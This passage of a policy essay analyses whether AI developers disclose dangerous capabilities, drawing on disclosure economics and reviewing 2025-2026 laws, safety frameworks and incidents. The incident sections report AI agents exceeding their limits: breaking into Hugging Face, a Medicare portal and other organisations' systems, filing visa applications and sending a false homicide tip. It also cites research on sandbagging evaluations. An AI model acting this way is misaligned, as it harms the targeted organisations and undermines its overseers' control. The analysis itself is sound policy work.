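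Officials may also be unable to absorb everything a developer could tell them. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's results. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled on average, but never sees the bad results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises a similar concern that AI developers' voluntary disclosures can mislead by including only what reflects well on them.

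These models may still make firms look more secretive than they are. Smith cites a 2020 finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but actual managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or worry that investors will sue them for a delay. A developer that deals with the same officials for years has similar reasons to be open.

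### Damages that follow the gain

The penalty F in the condition is a fixed sum. A court may instead tie damages to what the silent party gained, but Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that this can work badly. In his model, a seller may have an estimate of an asset's value and may withhold it. If an investigator discovers the withholding after the sale, the seller must pay the buyer a multiple of the overpayment.

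Suppose the asset would sell for 80 if the seller disclosed the estimate and for 100 if he said nothing. With a 30% chance of discovery and damages of twice the overpayment, the seller expects to pay 0.3 × 2 × 20 = 12, so he still expects to gain 8 by keeping quiet. A worse estimate would increase both his gain from silence and his expected damages, but the gain would always be larger. Damages change his decision only if they are more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the overpayment.

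Dye finds that, in a wide range of cases, raising the damages makes the seller disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller is dishonest will pay more for an asset he says nothing about, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government shouldn't have this side effect, since the buyer gets none of it.

### Choosing not to look

A developer that never tests its model has no results to hide, so it can't be penalized for concealment. Suppose that a model really is dangerous and that outsiders will find out with probability 0.6. In the earlier example, a developer that has tested the model will then disclose the results, because disclosing leaves it with 5 − 54 = −49 and hiding them leaves it with −51.6. A developer that never tests faces the same chance of discovery and of a strict rule as one that hides its results, but it faces no penalty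 and ends up with −39.6.

A developer that knows about the danger therefore reports it, but it would have been 9.4 better off not knowing. It will test only if testing has other benefits that make up for this loss, such as a chance to fix the problem before it causes an accident.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) models a similar choice for ordinary products. In the model, a firm doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. Suppose it earns 25 if customers know the product is harmless, 9 if they know it is harmful and 16 if they think the two are equally likely.

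If the law requires firms to publish what they know, testing gives the firm an even chance of earning 25 or 9. The average is 17, only 1 more than it would earn without testing. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Customers will then be suspicious of silent firms, so suppose that a silent firm earns 13. Testing gives an even chance of 25 or 13, an average of 19, which is 6 more than the 13 the firm would earn without testing. A firm whose tests cost 3 would therefore test if disclosure were voluntary but not if it were compulsory.

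Voluntary disclosure encourages testing partly because a firm can hide a bad result, and partly because a firm that doesn't test is suspected of hiding one. Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the information firms have and removes the unfair suspicion of firms that know nothing. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more published good results, which lead customers to buy harmless products they would otherwise have avoided.

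Voluntary disclosure leads developers to run more tests, but this advantage is worth less when the AI is dangerous. Developers disclose only the good results, and a regulator mostly needs the bad ones. The developer would know more about its own model and might make it safer, but officials would have to trust it to do so.

Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could fully control how much firms test. Actual rules require only limited testing. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but no longer. Officials would find it even harder to write a complete list of tests for AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that benchmarks often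 fail to capture important capabilities.

Officials could also ask which tests a developer ran, as well as what the tests showed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, makes this point in its comments on a 2025 draft report to California on frontier AI. It expects developers to be more reluctant to skip important tests in a rush to release a model if they have to admit it publicly. Polinsky and Shavell's model has no such rule, but it assumes that the state can sometimes find out whether a firm has information by compelling testimony under oath. The same power would help officials check which tests a developer had run.

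The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on liability. If a firm has to compensate customers for any harm, however careful it was, customers no longer care how risky the product is. In the model, compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, and the firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price. If the firm is liable only for carelessness in manufacture, it takes enough care to avoid liability, and compulsory disclosure again discourages testing.

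A firm that is liable for all the harm its product causes may want to publish bad news about it if customers can use that news to protect themselves. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for cyberattacks carried out with its model would want software makers to know what to fix. But liability creates this incentive only up to the amount the developer can pay, and the worst attacks might cost more than it owns.

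*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* extends the concern from tests to records. Developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of dangers when no rule requires them to keep such records and no outsider examines them. A developer might learn about a danger from its tests but leave little for a court or regulator to find.

### Rivals, staff and shared rules

Several features of the AI industry change the values in the condition. The table compares what the developer gains by disclosing, b + dF, with what it saves by staying silent.

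| Case | Gain from disclosing | Saving from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example: 0.3 chance of discovery | 11 | 25.2 | Silence |
| Four rivals, each with a 30% chance of revealing the same ability | 11 | 6.1 | Disclosure |
| Four rivals, each with a 5% chance | 11 | 20.5 | Silence |
| Rule also burdens rivals, so K falls to 40 | 11 | 10.1 | Disclosure |
| Second example: 0.6 chance of discovery | 17 | 14.4 | Disclosure |
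| Second example, with b and K both doubled | 22 | 28.8 | Silence |

In the first example, the developer would disclose the ability only if the commercial reward for showing it raised the benefit of disclosing from 5 to about 19. A reward that large is plausible for skills that customers want, such as finding flaws in their own software, but much less so for help with biological weapons, where nearly all the commercial effect would be bad publicity.

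Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which an outsider is more likely to take a step that harms a firm when the firm's news is good. In some outcomes, the firm discloses its news only when it is moderately good. A developer in that position would advertise a model good enough to sell but keep quiet about one that would alarm officials.

CDT also points out that more capable models may earn more, so a developer loses more if transparency requirements delay a release. It adds that such models may have more hazardous abilities, and that developers may see disclosing these as a risk to their reputation. The last row of the table shows that if the benefit of disclosure and the cost of a strict rule both doubled while the penalty stayed at 20, a developer that used to disclose could switch to silence. A fixed fine therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as models become more valuable.

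Hiding a dangerous ability can be pointless if a rival reveals the same one, and the same is true of a cheap safeguard. In the condition, the developer's savings from silence must therefore be multiplied by the chance that every rival also stays silent. With four rivals, disclosure is better if each has a 30% chance of revealing the same ability, and silence is better if each has a 5% chance.

A developer gains the most from keeping a capability to itself when it is well ahead of the others, because nobody else will find the same capability soon. Officials also need that developer's results the most. Its lead may bring a larger reward for showing the capability, but it also gives the developer a reason not to alert its rivals to what is possible.

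A hidden capability is more likely to be discovered once outside evaluators can use the model. CDT cites a case from March 2025 in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested OpenAI's o3-mini model on a hard mathematics benchmark and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own. But evaluators can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. A developer about to release a model has little to gain by hiding its abilities, because it can expect others to discover them soon. A developer that keeps the model for its own use can hide them for longer.

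Developers already disclose a little about their internal use of models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development. The paper proposes that developers disclose more and considers most of the risks of doing so minimal or manageable. But it concedes that even a high-level summary can't remove the risk that regulators will find a developer's internal practices concerning, which the condition represents as q1 − q0.

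It also warns that some information could do harm if it reached the wrong people. If a developer reported that it had moved much more computing power to its internal models, its rivals might speed up their own work. A developer that withholds such information may therefore benefit the public, at least as long as it tells the regulator.

Staff who know about a dangerous ability can reveal it even if outsiders have no access to the model. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of telling a regulator or a journalist. If 30 people know, the chance that somebody talks is 26%. If 81 people know, it passes 55%, the point at which the developer in the example would rather disclose the ability itself. If each person's chance were 0.5%, it would take 161 people. Colleagues don't decide independently, and one person who speaks may encourage others. But the example shows why whistleblower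 law matters even when nobody uses it, since protection that made each employee a little more willing to talk could lead the developer to disclose first. *The Closing Window* calls for such protection, along with compulsory reporting of capabilities and incidents.

The cost of a rule also depends on whom it binds. A developer would lose customers to its rivals if the rule applied only to it, but can recover some of the cost through its prices if the rule applies to everyone. In the example, it discloses the capability if this reduces the cost of the rule from 100 to below about 44. The developer could even gain from the rule if its rivals found it much harder to meet, as in Puller's model. But a national rule may not bind foreign developers, and a developer that expected to lose customers to them would still expect to bear most of the cost of 100.

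AI researchers have noted the temptation but have not measured it. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, observe that developers may have incentives for evaluations to understate what a system can do, even as these evaluations become a key part of regulation. This would go further than silence, because the developer would be giving officials a misleading result. It would also weaken unravelling further, since Grossman and Milgrom both assume that the firm can't misreport. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions whether AI companies would tell the government if they found evidence that their systems were dangerous.

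## Can today's AI regulators and developers bind their future selves?

A developer deciding whether to disclose information has to guess how much doing so will raise the chance of a stricter rule. That depends on who can change the rules, how fast, and whether they may use what the developer has told them. As of December 2026, no major government had firmly bound itself on any of these points, and neither had the developers.

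### What the laws require, and who can change them

The European Union imposes the most detailed duties on developers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

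A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Most large developers signed it, though Meta refused. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, quotes a provision that requires signatories to sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A developer whose model reaches its top tier therefore has to write a new one above it.

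Amending the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission can change the training threshold on its own, unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. It can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class, partly because of its test results, so a developer's own scores can lead to stricter duties without any change in the law. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is too weak to pose a systemic risk, which rewards it for making the model look less capable. The Act's confidentiality rules limit what officials may pass on or publish, but officials can still use what they learn from reports when they revise the thresholds.

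California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to a September 2026 explainer from the broadcaster CNA, its main requirement is that AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which partly matches the assumption in Grossman's and Milgrom's models that a firm can stay silent but can't lie.

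A simple majority of California's legislature can amend SB 53 if the governor agrees, and most amendments take effect the following January. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, so the people who write the next law may see a developer's report even if the public doesn't.

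New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, so a developer that had started preparing for the ban would have been preparing for a rule that never became law.

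The United States has no general federal duty of this kind, though it briefly had something close to one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the government to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation illustrates Laffont and Tirole's point that an administration can't bind its successors.

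Only general law remains. CNA explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it matters to investors. This rule now applies to Anthropic, which went public in the autumn of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if the discovery involves no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. A finding like OpenAI's about Astra in August falls largely into this gap.

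Bills in the Senate would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, or show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The White House published legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they would override state AI laws without creating a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. In the autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would also have displaced much state law, and for that reason the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Developers that report to California or New York can't be sure that Congress will leave either state's law in place.

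Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Its government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it introduced no such bill in the next two years. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* cites cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their safeguards to attack, then used the results to strengthen the safeguards. Either side can end such an arrangement at any time. No AI statute limits how ministers may use the findings if they do write a law.

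| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders reports on the largest models | Stricter |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Looser |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Stricter |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Stricter |
| December 2025 | New York enacts a weakened RAISE Act | Stricter |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress to override state AI laws | Looser, if Congress agrees |
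| July 2026 | EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI systems | Looser |
| August 2026 | Commission gains power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Stricter |

The European postponement resembles the relief in Kleit's model. The postponed duties cover AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and lending, and the first were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Lawmakers moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay left the duties for developers of general-purpose models in place, but those developers now know that the EU will move a deadline when an industry isn't ready.

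In most of the models in earlier sections, the firm can predict the regulator's next step. A developer in 2026, however, faces rules that may tighten, weaken or disappear after an election. This uncertainty should reduce its fear of the ratchet, since a stricter rule may not last, but it also reduces the reward for preparing early. Any information the developer gives one government still remains available to the next.

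### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses in a safety framework and then comply with that framework, but the law doesn't list dangerous abilities or specify which safeguards each one calls for. The Code of Practice similarly leaves signatories to define their own tiers. In practice, much of the content of AI law is in safety frameworks that developers write and can rewrite.

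Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce their own, and four more later made the same promise. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve explained how the company would update the document.

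To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tests it in ways meant to bring out its full ability and compares the results with written descriptions. For biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

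The company writes the description, runs the tests and decides whether the model fits. This lets it narrow a rule just when the rule would apply, as two companies did in cases described by Gallagher, who writes about the findings of a watchdog called the Midas Project. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the rule didn't apply to coding models. When OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026, critics said the framework required safeguards that the company hadn't shown it had. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

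xAI's rule was a clear line with a number in it, and OpenAI's was a description that called for judgment. Neither rule held, so precision alone doesn't seem to make a framework reliable.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

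The pledge always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that reached one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's public log of revisions to its safety policy lists eight versions in less than three years, and several came just as a requirement was about to constrain the company. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and the next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The level 3 security standard already had a footnote excluding theft by highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. In May 2025, the same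 month it put the level 3 safeguards into effect, the company widened that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. On February 10, 2026, it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which replaced that threshold with a more distant one.

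The timing doesn't prove bad faith, although it looks bad. A company learns most about whether a requirement makes sense when it tries to meet it, so an honest company would also make many of its revisions then. Anthropic had also promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models even if they stayed below the threshold, and it did so for Opus 4.6. From the dates alone, an outsider can't tell whether a company is revising a requirement because of what it has learned or to avoid meeting it. Regulators in the 1970s had the same problem with carmakers, which could have been struggling to comply or stalling.

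Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. It kept the level 3 safeguards and moved more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

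Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after better models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to prompt governments to act. Third, one company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered the strictest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) impossible at present.

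Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason, which involves private information. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have committed the company to a pause or slowdown, which he thought would badly damage it and do the public little good. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expects staff to find it easier to write honest risk reports when a particular conclusion no longer triggers a heavy self-imposed penalty.

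The critics mostly accept that the pressure was real. Gallagher points out that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast. Another reader complained that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

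Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exit, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly because using the exit would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the new reports, and note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

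### Why a promise to oneself is weak

A company that makes a pledge benefits early, through easier recruitment, more trust and perhaps gentler regulation. The burden comes later, when the dangerous model exists and the pledge requires the company to pause. By then it already has the staff and the trust, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to pause. The government in the flood plain example is in the same position once people have built their houses.

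Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose 60 by pausing and 15, in trust, by openly dropping its pledge to pause. It drops the pledge, as anyone who knew the numbers could have predicted from the start. The developer might instead interpret the evidence in its own favor and decide that its model is just below the threshold. If it has a one in four chance of being found out and losing 50, the expected loss is 12.5, the smallest of the three. A pledge that is too damaging to keep therefore gives the developer a reason to hide what its model can do, partly from itself.

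The developer will keep a pledge that costs less than 12.5, so it installs adequate safeguards if they cost 10. This fits Anthropic's experience with level 3, which the company managed at what it called reasonable cost. Karnofsky similarly concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. The developer would also keep the pledge if its rivals had to pause too and the cost of pausing fell to 10. Anthropic describes this dependence on rivals as a collective action problem.

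Dropping the pledge removes the developer's reason to hide that its model is dangerous, because admitting it no longer commits the company to act. Version 3.0 partly resembles the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model, who gets an honest answer by promising not to use it. Outsiders learn more about the risk but have less assurance that the company will act on it.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments for any reason, with minimal immediate consequences unless governments and the public pay attention. He notes that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

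Voluntary safeguards can still bind companies if courts or regulators make them mandatory. Wildeford explains that courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies normally do, so a safeguard that becomes common may turn into a legal minimum. Karnofsky originally hoped regulators would treat voluntary practices as a floor, and he now thinks it is much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He wants the ratchet to turn one company's good practice into a requirement for all. As in Puller's model, a company may welcome this if it expects its rivals to struggle to comply.

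On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs and is now compulsory for training its most capable models. The revision tightened the rules, and it also gave regulators a cost figure for such monitoring, the kind of information that firms in ratchet models try to hide.

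Turning a voluntary promise into a legal one can also lead a company to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of relying on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the new document much thinner, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which no court would enforce. SB 53 also allows a developer to change its legal framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

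By the end of 2026, developers were slowing down without a pledge that required it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic, which had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, called the delay a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. A company with discretion can be stricter than its old rules, but it can also end a delay whenever it chooses.

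Some of Anthropic's newer arrangements leave less to its managers' discretion. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes going further, with federal laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators stationed inside every developer, limit how far AI may speed up its own development, and control the overall pace. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would make Anthropic's own promises easier to keep, but Congress could still repeal it.

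## What happened when developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026?

A developer that fears the ratchet effect expects officials to respond to a disclosure with tougher demands. Developers disclosed enough in 2026 to allow a rough check of whether this happens. Officials did ask for more as the year went on, but some of their demands followed discoveries by someone other than the developer, and others concerned the incident itself or the developer's delay in reporting it.

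### Mythos and Fable, April to June

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, though no law required it to. According to China Daily (2026), the announcement helped speed up the Trump administration's work on AI, and in early June the president signed an executive order calling for voluntary reviews of the most advanced models. The order was a mild response, since it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

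A much harsher one came days later. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and officials hadn't explained their concerns in detail beforehand.

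Approving a model and blocking it three days later is what a firm would fear from a regulator that can't commit. But between the two decisions, the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a possible weakness in Fable's safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. The company had published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes personal clashes that made matters worse.

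An outsider therefore supplied the information, and officials objected to what Anthropic did with it. The April announcement may still have mattered indirectly, because it had already alarmed the administration, and officials who believe a model is dangerous will worry more about a gap in its safeguards.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests, July

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems a few days earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI said so publicly before the end of the month, at most eleven days later. It also let METR investigate, and both organisations published detailed findings on August 26.

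In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find no federal law that clearly required OpenAI to report any of this. State laws define a critical safety incident so narrowly that no case of this kind had clearly met the definition by the end of November. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". The term covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

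OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission's AI Office anyway. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. A developer could take this as a warning against coming forward, since the office can't find fault with a report it never receives. But the office would have had reason to investigate even without a report, and probably a stronger reason, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI had named itself.

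Anthropic made its own disclosure on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. The public therefore learned of the first incident at least three months after it happened. Again, no law clearly required the disclosure. Official measures responding specifically to it are hard to find. CNA dates lawmakers' debate about stronger controls to OpenAI's July announcement and mentions Anthropic's incidents only as a later addition.

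According to the newsletter AI Central, the sponsors of a Senate bill did cite a different Anthropic disclosure, that its models had assisted in weapons research. The bill would require developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks. This is the closest any event of 2026 came to the ratchet in the economists' models, because a company volunteered information and legislators used it as an argument for regulating that company. The bill would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it threatens Anthropic less than a rule aimed only at the company that disclosed.

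### Astra, August

OpenAI announced within a day that it couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber ability in Astra. No law required the announcement and no outsider could have discovered this, so Astra should be a good test of what follows a purely voluntary disclosure. The first demands came from OpenAI's own framework, which called for stronger safeguards. Officials let the company begin releasing the model on September 3, four weeks after the announcement.

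Two cases are too few to show that a developer does better by reporting a danger itself, together with its plans for controlling it, than by leaving an outsider to report it. The cases also differ in other ways. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government, which had put it on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military uses of its models. OpenAI's August statements also covered the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can tell which piece of news officials were reacting to in the following weeks.

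### The Medicare portal, September

In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. American law didn't clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone.

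OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The complaint was that its notice was late and careless. The episode gives a company in OpenAI's position a reason to disclose faster next time, because an earlier message would have been better received. The company could also conclude that it is safer not to disclose a breach nobody has noticed, though this would be a large risk because the Australians could later find out.

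### A false tip and twenty visa forms, October

On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them and found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. The next day Anthropic informed the White House, and that evening published a report on these and other unintended actions. On July 18 one of its models had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

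Anthropic found the incidents in late September. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, Anthropic notified every agency involved and restricted some types of internet access for its models. It considered the behaviour less severe than in earlier incidents and described the real-world impact as minimal.

The official response came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in its official documents.) *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the force's statement on October 9, the day Anthropic had contacted the force. The statement described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. It told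 Anthropic to be fully open with the public and those affected, and to remedy any harm. It also told the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional".

The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the force isn't a regulator. The White House accord that AI companies had signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline for doing so.

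### What Washington built in October

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. On October 16 three federal agencies published voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were NIST, which writes technical standards; the NSA, which handles signals intelligence; and CISA, which protects civilian networks.

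The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions don't count as uninstructed if an attacker manipulated the agent into taking them. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

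These definitions cover events that outsiders would rarely discover. The chance of discovery is close to zero for a near-miss, so under the disclosure condition a developer gains little by reporting one unless it wants to be helpful or expects something in return. The agencies ask developers to notify anyone whose systems were affected and to meet their legal reporting duties. They also invite developers to share further information about incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

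In The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the lawyer Frances Green expects the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. She notes that the agencies don't discuss legal privilege, which decides whether a company can keep its internal investigation out of court. A developer that writes a frank report in good faith can't be sure how others will use it.

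Clayton went further in a television interview on October 17. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that he cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting. He said of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also wanted companies to be candid with the government. The force had 120 days from its creation, until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations.

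In early December, the companies that had signed the September accord agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). They planned for the independent board that would check their compliance to meet by January 31.

The federal government will also need staff who can understand what developers send. Delo puts the annual budget of NIST's AI centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. It also says the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September is of little use until each government gets the information from its own companies.

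### Would the demands have come anyway?

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers became public at the end of September, after two months of disclosures. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosures may have widened the inquiry but can't have started it.

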